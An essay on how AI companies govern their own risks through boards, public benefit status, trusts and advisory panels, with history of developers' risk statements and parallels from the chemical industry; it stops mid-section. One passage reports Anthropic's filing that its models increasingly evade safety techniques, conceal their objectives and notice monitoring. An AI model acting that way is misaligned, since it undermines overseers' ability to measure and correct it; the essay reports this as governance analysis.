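# How AI companies govern their own risks through boards, advisory panels and published governance structures

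## Boards, committees and advisory panels in an AI company

Companies that develop artificial intelligence largely decide for themselves which of its dangers to look for and what to do about them. Since 2014 several have set up special bodies to do this: ethics boards, panels of outside experts, committees of employees who assess a model before its release and, more unusually, a nonprofit that controls the business or a trust that elects most of its directors. The board of directors is legally in charge of the company, and a newer body's power depends mostly on its connection to that board or to the chief executive whom the board appoints.

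The risks differ greatly in scale. Some fall on individual users, as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or deepens a teenager's despair. Catastrophic misuse means using a model to do large-scale harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue ends their developers did not intend, and nobody manages to stop or correct them. People inside the industry treat this as a real possibility. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano (2026) wrote of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential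 risks to humanity" when it filed to sell shares to the public.

Most of the people exposed to such risks own no shares in the company. Corporate law chiefly protects those who do.

### The board of directors and the people who elect it

Delaware law matters most here because most of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated there, as are Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs those who manage it. In practice, according to Practical Law's guide for lawyers, *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), the board appoints and supervises the officers who run the company from day to day, including the chief executive, and makes the largest decisions itself, such as whether to sell the business.

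Shareholders' two basic rights are to elect the directors and to sell their shares. They cannot hire or fire executives. In 2015 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, ruled that shareholders could not give themselves that power by rewriting the company's by-laws. Shareholders who want a different chief executive must therefore elect different directors, who may not agree to the change.

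Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director at any time, with or without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, so that only some face election each year, shareholders need cause to remove one unless the company's charter (its founding legal document) provides otherwise. The charter can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause.

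A share class is a category of stock with its own voting rights and claim on profits. Companies use classes to separate control from ownership. If a company sells the public 100 million shares with one vote each, and its founders keep 20 million shares with ten votes each, the founders own a sixth of the company but cast two-thirds of the votes. At Anthropic, a single share held by a company that the founders own carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found more than one share class in 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Founders usually benefit, but share classes can also let a nonprofit or a trust choose a company's directors while owning little or none of it.

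### What directors owe, and how far courts defer to them

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide and to read critically what managers give them. According to the State of Delaware's official summary, *The Delaware Way*, judges step in only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do, and even then a charter may free directors from paying damages. The duty of loyalty is stricter. Directors must act in good faith for the company, put its interests before their own, and not have it break the law for profit. No charter can free them from paying damages if they breach this duty.

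Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess directors who decide with due care, in good faith and without a conflicting interest, however badly the decision turns out. The rule protects a board whether it responds to a worrying safety report by holding back a profitable model or by releasing it.

Directors can also be liable for failing to oversee a company's risks. Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes two forms of this claim, known as a Caremark claim after the case. Shareholders can allege that directors never set up a system to inform them about risks, or that they set one up and consciously ignored it. Either way, the shareholders must show bad faith. Courts scrutinize directors more closely when the risk is critical to the business, and Matera argues that AI becomes such a risk once a company's core operations depend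 on it. This seems hard to dispute for a company whose whole product is AI.

A Delaware judge once called the claim that directors failed in their duty of oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes the remark in its account of a recent ruling about Boeing. In 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing aircraft in flight, some years after two crashes of another Boeing model had killed hundreds of people. Shareholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers. The directors had received reports of safety violations that went on for years, but they also had a committee of independent directors with engineering and aviation expertise, and they discussed safety at every board meeting. In August 2026 the court dismissed the case. The judge reasoned that the reports could be evidence that the warning system was working, and that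 how to respond to them was a matter of business judgement, even though the response had brought little improvement.

In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden read the ruling as a return to a stricter approach to such suits, but note that the facts favored Boeing: the accident caused only minor injuries, and nobody showed that the board had chosen to break the law. They contrast it with a 2025 case against Regions Bank, where a claim went ahead because directors had allegedly let an illegal practice continue for a year and a half while they looked for revenue to replace it. By analogy, directors of an AI company who create a safety committee, read its reports and respond poorly would probably escape liability, while directors who never asked about safety might not. A shareholder's case is even weaker where no statute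 forbids the release of a dangerous model.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company may spend money on safety only to the extent that it serves the shareholders financially. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must instead balance the shareholders' financial interest, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware created this type of company in 2013, and the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen that are publicly traded or about to be.

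Until July 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on what duties these directors owe. The first case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students and was about to run short of cash. A committee of its board accepted a rescue deal that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Holders of more than half the shares asked for a vote and did not get one. Some of them sued, arguing that the committee had not looked hard enough for a better offer.

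Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price for shareholders. Glover and Korn (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, explain that the judge would not apply that rule because it contradicts the duty to balance. He dismissed the suit under a provision that protects any balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake, and did not decide in a way that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition excludes almost no decisions because, as Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, the judge equated it with corporate waste, which in practice means giving something away for nothing. Glover and Korn warn against reading too much into the case, since the shareholders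 had conceded important points and challenged only the board's search for better terms. A suit against a board that had never informed itself about dangers to the public might have a better chance.

So the form mostly allows directors to put safety ahead of profit without wronging the shareholders, though after an informed look at both they may also do the opposite. Voting shareholders still elect the directors, and the people affected by the company get no vote. Those people can't enforce the balance between profit and safety either, because under the statute directors owe no duty to a person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by a product can still sue over the injury, but only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million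 if that is less. That alternative makes a large difference. OpenAI's *Our structure* values a 26% stake in the unlisted company at about $130 billion, which would put the 2% threshold at about $10 billion.

The company must report on its public purpose at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, unless its charter or by-laws require publication. Since 2020, the statute has no longer required a supermajority of shareholders to turn the company back into an ordinary one. A charter can be stricter than the statute. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that its company directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security issues.

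### Five kinds of body

Companies have set up five kinds of oversight body around this legal framework. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though individual companies depart from it.

| Body | Who appoints it | Do its decisions bind? | What it can see | Who can abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside advisory panel | Executives or the board of directors | No | Whatever the company chooses to show it | Whoever set it up |
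| Internal review committee | The chief executive or other executives | Only while the executives agree to follow them | Potentially a great deal, since its members work there | The executives |
| Committee of the board | The full board, from among its own directors | Yes, within the powers the board has delegated | Company records and officers' reports | The full board |
| Controlling nonprofit | Usually its own directors, who choose their successors | Yes, through its power over the company's directors and any approval rights | What contracts, observers and shared directors bring it | Its own directors can give up control, under a state attorney general's supervision |
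| Trust with power to elect directors | The company at first, then the sitting trustees | Yes on who sits on the board, no on what the company does | Notice of some actions, and information on request, within limits | Depends on the trust agreement and the charter; sometimes a large majority of shareholders |

The first two rows cover most of what companies have called an ethics board. CMS's *What is an AI ethics board?* (2018), an early guide from a law firm, suggested that the board might examine research proposals, audit how the company uses AI and handle complaints, and that it should answer to another body. An internal committee can answer to the board of directors, while a panel of outsiders can answer to the public if it publishes its findings, though the company then gives away confidential information. CMS also noted that an approval step delays a product in a fast-moving field,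 and that colleagues may come to think of ethics as somebody else's job.

The law recognises a committee of the board, and only directors can sit on it. The committee can use nearly all the powers of the full board, except changing the by-laws and approving matters that need a shareholder vote. An outside expert can advise the committee, and the directors may rely on that advice in good faith, but the expert has no vote. Under the Delaware Code, a company's charter can also give some of the board's powers to other people, so outsiders could hold binding authority if shareholders agreed to write it in. A contract can do something similar. Where the company writes down such a power matters, because a chief executive can rewrite an internal policy far more easily than a charter.

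A controlling nonprofit has its own directors, who owe a duty to its mission and to the public, and a state attorney general supervises them. The weakness of this arrangement is that the same people may sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's. When they do, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

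The trust is the newest of the five. Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped design Anthropic's trust, and their *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees run to achieve an aim rather than to enrich a beneficiary. Its special shares let it vote for directors but entitle it to almost no money. The trustees can choose directors they believe in but cannot give them orders, because directors, once elected, owe their duties to the company and its shareholders like any others.

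Outside assessors have begun to check whether AI companies have governing bodies besides the board of directors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes this as one item in scoring companies' safety frameworks, the published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them. A developer whose framework mentioned no such body got zero on that item.

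### Four powers

These bodies can hold four powers: to be informed, to advise, to veto and to dismiss. Which of these a body holds is a better guide to its strength than its name.

Being informed means getting facts in time to act on them. This is the only power a non-voting observer has at board meetings. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced such a seat for Christiano on the company's board. Advance notice is another way of being informed. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the company's charter before its share offering, the trust must receive notice before certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This is presumably so that the directors it elects can try to stop them.

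An advisory body can make recommendations to whoever makes the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. An executive who ignores such advice faces few consequences if it stays private, and more if the advisers can publish it or take it to the directors.

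A veto is the power to stop a particular act. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, for example, can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A veto is the most direct of the four powers, but it depends heavily on the first, because a committee cannot halt a release it has not been told about, or judge one from a summary that omits the bad results.

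The power to dismiss is broader but takes longer to have an effect. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but a nonprofit or a trust can usually dismiss only directors. Trustees who object to a release must therefore persuade or replace the directors, who must then overrule or replace the chief executive. The company may have released the model by then. It can also be unclear whether the decision will reach the directors at all. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic to defer to its board on such decisions. Dismissal works best as a threat, but only if the chief executive believes that the directors or trustees would carry it out.

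## How AI developers described the risks of their own work before 2020

Some people trying to build very capable AI described it as a possible catastrophe years before their companies had anyone responsible for overseeing that risk. Most had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across many fields much as people do, unlike a program that can do little except play chess. How much they said about the dangers, and how bluntly, depended a good deal on their audience.

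### What developers told one another

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good raised the possibility that machines able to improve themselves would quickly become much smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up the idea in the early 2000s and asked what goals such a machine would pursue. A first "seed" AI might improve itself until it could take control of the planet, and it would then pursue whatever goals its programmers had given it. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) places Yudkowsky among those who think safe goals are so hard to design that seemingly minor mistakes could be catastrophic. In 2004 he proposed that programmers design the machine to work out what humanity wants instead of writing human ethics into it directly, partly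 because he thought ethics too subtle to program and partly so that everyone, not only the designers, would have a say. The proposal left unclear whose wishes would count and how to settle disagreements between them.

Barrett and Baum later split the argument into six conditions that must all hold for this kind of catastrophe to occur: superintelligence is possible, somebody creates the seed AI, people fail to contain it, people fail to give it safe goals, it does not arrive at safe goals on its own, and no human or machine deters it from pursuing the goals it has. Anyone who rejects a single condition can dismiss the catastrophe, and developers had different conditions in mind.

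Ben Goertzel, who leads the open-source project OpenCog, thought that people could teach an AGI safe goals and that the process was not especially fragile. OpenCog's developers wrote that an AGI should reliably reach "a much higher level of commonsensically ethical behavior than any human being". They added that their detailed work on its goals had done nothing to weaken this belief, but they had not yet built an AGI to test it on. Goertzel worried more about who would own AGI. He feared that large corporations would use it to concentrate wealth and influence government policy, and he wanted developers to share their code. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that shared code would put every competitor on the same footing, making for a closer race to be first.

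Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and then the AI company Numenta, saw little to worry about. According to a conference summary reproduced in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014), he expected to finish reverse engineering the brain's cortex in less than five years and told the audience that AI was not inherently dangerous, although the ability to self-replicate was. In 2015 he wrote that he did not see "machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity". Yet two years later he wrote that humanity's survival might depend on building truly intelligent machines, so he considered how the technology might help humanity survive but not how it might threaten that survival. Eray Özkural, the developer of a small project called Omega, dismissed the risk more harshly in 2017, calling it "comical" and a "schizophrenic delusion".

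In 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg spoke frankly about the risks of AI. He was answering questions that an interviewer had emailed to many AI experts. Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely humans were to go extinct within about a year of human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He also saw a chicken-and-egg problem, since nobody could make a machine safe without knowing how it would work. He feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies or governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

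Legg also told TIME that he would bring up AGI and its risks with people to "see how they react to it", because many found such talk "completely bonkers" and he valued people who were comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art. Even those who believed in AGI mostly expected a long wait. When researchers surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would pass a Turing test by 2040, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. People in this position had little to lose by speaking candidly, since they had no product to sell and no shareholders to alarm. DeepMind's founders acted on their concern when Google bought the company in 2014, by asking for an ethics board.

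### What OpenAI told the public

Sam Altman was a start-up investor when he wrote the 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everybody. He helped to found OpenAI later that year.

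OpenAI's official mission statement was much calmer. Fortune (2026) found the same wording in its filings for 2016 and 2017. OpenAI's goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology", spread the benefits widely and share its plans openly. The word "safe" is almost the only trace of what Altman had called the greatest threat. The only danger the statement may hint at is pressure from investors for a financial return. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes Altman making this explicit in 2017: "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole."

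In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI acknowledged three ways its own work could go wrong. First, AGI might harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Second, OpenAI would need a great deal of money, and conflicts of interest among its staff and backers could compromise the broad benefit it promised. Third, the last stage of development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

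OpenAI made an unusual promise to counter the race to build AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise had some theoretical support. In a mathematical model that Fitzgerald and colleagues describe, the danger grows with the number of competitors, how evenly matched they are, and how strongly each prefers its own AGI to a rival's. A developer that would rather help a careful rival than beat it therefore has less reason to skimp on safety.

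OpenAI's promise to step aside for a competitor was weak because OpenAI would decide for itself whether the competitor was careful enough, and it named nobody who could overrule that decision. OpenAI revised its principles in April 2026, and the new version no longer mentions stepping aside, according to a report carried by index.vn.

In written testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives in April 2018, Clark (2018), speaking for OpenAI, gave a milder account of the risks. He described AI safety as essentially the study of how to keep increasingly powerful systems "predictable and interpretable". That definition is accurate as far as it goes, and a congressional office could use it, but it gives little hint that the head of OpenAI had written about the end of humanity three years earlier.

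### What most projects said, or left out

Yudkowsky, Legg and Altman all discussed danger, so they are a poor guide to what AI developers in general said. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to find every active AGI project. He searched 11 technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists and the web, and found 45 projects in 30 countries. Three years later Fitzgerald and colleagues, including Baum, added searches of the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, took suggestions from readers, and found 72 projects in 37 countries. Their wider search also found projects that Baum had missed, which raised the count for 2017 to 70, so the field had hardly grown.

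The researchers counted a project as active if it had put out any visible update in the previous three years. They left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, because there were too many to examine individually. They made an exception for groups that said they were trying to build AGI, and they included OpenAI and DeepMind.

The researchers then read each project's public statements and classified the project by seven attributes, including its goals and its engagement with safety. They rated engagement as "active" if the project had dedicated efforts on AGI safety, "moderate" if it acknowledged the issue but had no such efforts, and "dismissive" if it argued that the concerns were mistaken. The table shows the results for both years.

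| Engagement with safety | The original 45 projects from 2017 | All 70 projects known to be active in 2017 | The 72 projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| No position found | 26 | 39 | 38 |

In 2020, a quarter of the projects were doing something about safety, and Fitzgerald and colleagues could find no position on it for just over half. They applied the "active" label generously. Leabra, a university project that models the brain, got it for a paper with "some initial ideas" about safer AGI, and a French robotics group got it for work on safety when robots interact with people. OpenAI and DeepMind, which collaborated on long-term safety research, got the same label. Fitzgerald and colleagues call their method interpretive, and they describe Leabra as moderate in one place and active in another.

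Of the 72 projects, 38 said they wanted to benefit humanity and 26 said they wanted to advance knowledge. Fewer mentioned animals, ecosystems or the good of advanced beings, possibly including the AGI itself. A project could state several goals, and 18 stated none. Companies tended to cite benefiting humanity, while universities tended to cite advancing knowledge.

Both surveys describe a group of companies that cared about humanity and safety, and a group of academics who pursued knowledge and ignored safety. The 2020 figures support this only weakly. That year, 19 of the 42 projects based purely in companies were engaged with safety, meaning active or moderate, compared with 5 of the 13 based purely in universities. If one more of those 13 had been engaged, the gap would have closed. The difference by goal is somewhat larger, with 11 of the 20 purely humanitarian projects engaged, compared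 with 4 of the 11 that sought only knowledge.

Fitzgerald and colleagues concede that some of the other 38 projects may have worked on safety without saying so, but still think the data strongly suggest widespread neglect. Their figures on profit are a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. Only 3 projects named profit as a goal, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies, and this doesn't show that the other 42 had no interest in money. Many of the 38 projects were also tiny, and some were one person's hobby, for which a missing safety statement means very little. The survey also found no position on AGI safety for Microsoft's AI research group, where the omission means more because the group had over 100 researchers, though many were not working on AGI.

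Public statements can also mislead, since a reckless project can present itself as responsible. But a project that stayed silent had made no public commitment that outsiders could later hold it to. This increasingly concerned companies, because between 2017 and 2020 the number of projects in private companies rose from 32 to 39, while the number in universities fell from 21 to 15. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw this shift as a reason to pay more attention to corporate governance.

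### What Anthropic told investors

Ortutay (2026) notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that a company selling shares to the public has to disclose the risks to potential buyers. Buyers who lose money can sue if the company left out an important risk, while listing one that never materializes does it very little harm. Lawyers therefore list risks generously, and the presence of a warning alone doesn't tell a reader how worried the company is.

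The length of a risk section is also a poor guide to how dangerous a company's work is. Anthropic gave 93 of the 335 pages in its October 2026 filing to risk factors, while SpaceX's earlier filing gave them 38 of more than 250. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. But the second-longest section, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that is not accused of endangering humanity. Many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary business risks, such as keeping staff and dealing with regulators.

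Anthropic's warnings described problems with models it already had, whereas Yudkowsky and Legg could only reason about machines that did not exist. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several of these warnings. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or end up "operating outside of our intended controls". It also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), which appeared a month before the public filing, adds that models can be aware of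 monitoring, which makes their safety harder to assess.

Investors mainly need to know what a risk would do to their money, and the warnings are written accordingly. Anthropic said its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to accidents, regulation or a damaged reputation and "could adversely affect our business". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investors can use that information, but the warning about existential risks is much harder to price, because if the worst happened no other investment would pay out either. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) also notes how hard it is for investors to gauge the promise and peril of the technology.

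Most of the press found the warnings extraordinary, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely, thought them too mild. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that existential risk "is mentioned briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic treats most alignment problems as prosaic. He thinks the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. A passive sentence can leave out who is doing the dangerous thing. His complaint seems fair for the statements about humanity as a whole, which concern advanced AI in general. It is less fair for the passages about Anthropic's own code and safety research, where the company says plainly whose models might misbehave.

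Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, has estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade. Legg gave similar figures in a 2011 interview.

The biggest change since the early texts is in how developers approach the race to build AI. Legg feared such a race, and OpenAI once promised to drop out of one. In the prospectus, Anthropic stressed that it must keep releasing new models to stay competitive, and admitted that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. Mowshowitz thinks the company would slow development only if the whole industry did. He also reads the core of its business plan as recursive self-improvement, the process at the center of Yudkowsky's warnings, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without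 it.

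## Why companies set up their own oversight, and how it fared in other industries

There is a serious argument for letting an AI company try to restrain itself, even though it seems badly placed to do so when it must keep releasing models to stay competitive. The argument has four premises.

### The case for self-governance

The first premise is that developers know their systems before anyone else does, because they train and test a model before outsiders can use it. A public agency may never match their knowledge. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission judged that no government body could rival the oil industry's depth of expertise, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

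The second reason is that law is slow and, even once it arrives, leaves a lot open. In teaching slides on AI and corporate law, Gadinis (2026) argues that a company which has obeyed every rule knows the legal limits but "has not been told which way to walk". Companies use their own structures to decide most of what the law leaves open.

The third premise is that the harm may fall on people outside the company. In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that regulation cannot make companies bear the full cost of such harm, and that some of it is cheaper to avoid than to repair. For example, leaving coal in the ground costs less than removing its pollution from the air. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, takes their work as its starting point.

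Finally, a company can commit to limits on its future conduct before much money is at stake. Founders with no product, like OpenAI's in 2015, give up very little when they promise to put safety ahead of profit.

The argument depends mostly on this last premise. A developer knows enough and moves fast enough to act early, but it has little financial reason to do so if outsiders bear the harm. If later managers or investors can undo the founders' promise once it becomes expensive, the company will profit from ignoring a danger it understands better than anyone else.

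### Less public motives, and how to recognize ethics washing

Companies also gain from oversight in ways they advertise less. AI developers compete for a small number of skilled researchers, some of whom worry about what they are building and may prefer an employer with a safety board. A company may also want a better reputation, or hope to persuade legislators that new laws are unnecessary. Nash studied the environmental codes that American trade associations impose on their members, and found such codes only in industries that the public distrusted or thought unsafe.

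Ethics washing is the charge that a company displays ethical oversight to win trust or avoid regulation without changing what it does. Motive is a poor test, because even a sincere founder can create a powerless board, and a board set up cynically can later prove hard to control. A better test is whether the oversight body changes what the company does when safety is expensive. Good evidence would be the body stopping a release that executives wanted, at a visible cost in sales. A list of principles or a count of meetings provides almost no evidence of this.

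The test is hard to apply to a body that has never blocked anything. Executives may bring it only safe proposals because they know it would refuse the others, or it may approve whatever they bring. Outsiders can then only judge the body by whether it could refuse a proposal and whether it would hear about a problem in time.

### A release decision with a rival

The most obvious objection to self-governance is competition. In a hypothetical example, a developer and its rival have each finished a model with the same safety flaw, which would take a few months to fix. If both release now, each earns $500 million. If only one waits to fix the flaw, it earns $200 million and the other earns $800 million. If both wait, each earns $480 million.

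A flawed model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $50 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $500 million. The developer would pay only a tenth of the damage, because victims cannot prove every claim or collect more than the developer has. The table gives the developer's expected profit after it pays its share.

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer releases now** | $450 million | $750 million |
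| **Developer waits** | $200 million | $480 million |

A company makes more by releasing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both release and each makes $450 million, although each would have made more if both had waited.

Now suppose the developer has an internal body with a binding veto, and that body counts all the damage, not only the company's tenth. If the rival releases, waiting costs the developer $300 million in sales but avoids $500 million of expected damage, so the body blocks the release. It would do so whenever the chance of an accident was above 0.6%, while executives who looked only at profit would release the model unless the chance was above 6%.

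The veto cannot stop the rival, which still does best by releasing and now has most of the customers. If the rival's model is no more dangerous than before, total expected damage falls from $1 billion to $500 million. But if damage grows with sales, the rival's larger share raises the expected damage from its model to $800 million, and the veto prevents only $200 million of damage. The developer, meanwhile, makes $200 million instead of $450 million, so its investors and staff have a reason to want the veto removed.

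If both companies had a veto, each would make $480 million, more than it would by racing. A developer might therefore agree to wait if its rival also waits, but it would need a way to check that the rival was doing so, and competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. The example also leaves out customers who would pay more for a safer model. If there were enough of these customers, waiting could pay even without a veto.

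### Who chooses the overseers, and who ends up in control

Companies usually choose the first members of their own oversight bodies, and can choose people who are unlikely to challenge them. Similarly, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research which found that when companies tie executive pay to environmental and social targets, executives nearly always meet them because the targets are set to be easy to meet.

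Overseers who answer to nobody pose a different danger. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by Fried and Reiter, objects that OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors who want profit and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. The paper finds only one earlier case of this arrangement, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it, and concludes that the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. This is weak evidence because it comes from one company. Foundations control many European companies, and the Harvard chapter reports that research finds these relatively profitable. It also reports some sign that a foundation helps preserve the mission if its directors keep their distance from the company's managers.

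Even well-chosen overseers may lose control to the people who supply money and labor. Hart and Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for a public company's gradual loss of its social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers to buy the company and raise its profits by making it "dirty". Each small shareholder might prefer a clean company, but one shareholder's decision will not determine the outcome, so the shareholder feels no responsibility and sells. Directors who want to keep their seats expect this and make the company dirty themselves. The remedies Hart and Zingales proposed take power from shareholders through charter provisions, shares with unequal votes or a board like a charity's.

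The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic used these remedies against the wrong people, and that the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without. In February 2024 a sale of OpenAI employees' shares valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft was a major investor and also ran the servers OpenAI depended on. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, pressure from staff and Microsoft brought him back within days.

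The chapter's account of those events is admittedly speculative, and the employees may have sincerely thought that Altman served the mission better than the board did. A stronger reply is that staff who can cripple a company by leaving can also do so when it neglects safety. Anthropic's founders did leave OpenAI, though their departure also gave it another competitor.

The chapter considers two ways to weaken the profit motive. A company could give staff more shares if it met safety goals over, say, three years. But safety is hard to measure, a board that had drifted from the company's mission could distort the measurements, and three years is too short for dangers that take decades to appear. The company could instead pay staff and suppliers in cash raised by selling special bonds. One kind needs no repayment if the company meets its social goals, while another converts into shares if the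 company abandons its mission, diluting everyone else's stake. Finding enough buyers would be difficult, given what AI development costs.

All of this assumed the companies were private. Selling shares to the public, as Anthropic set out to do in 2026, brings in small shareholders like those Hart and Zingales describe, although the founders' majority of the general vote would make a hostile bid very difficult.

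Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law professor at Harvard, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. His *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) draws lessons from the turmoil at OpenAI. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports his conclusion that once AI becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". He wrote that inventive company structures "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", and wanted governments to use the kind of extraordinary controls they apply to nuclear proliferation.

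The best reply accepts most of this argument but adds that a board, though useless after control is lost, might stop the release that would lead to losing it. Tallarita thinks that good corporate governance can help during a transition to public control, and three years later companies still make most of these decisions. In November 2026 he discussed what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts with profit, in the conversation *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026). Other dangerous industries have tried to police themselves, and their results help somewhat with that question.

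### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Members chose their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but had never done so.

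In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used federally required reports of toxic emissions, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and counted anything above the prediction as poor performance.

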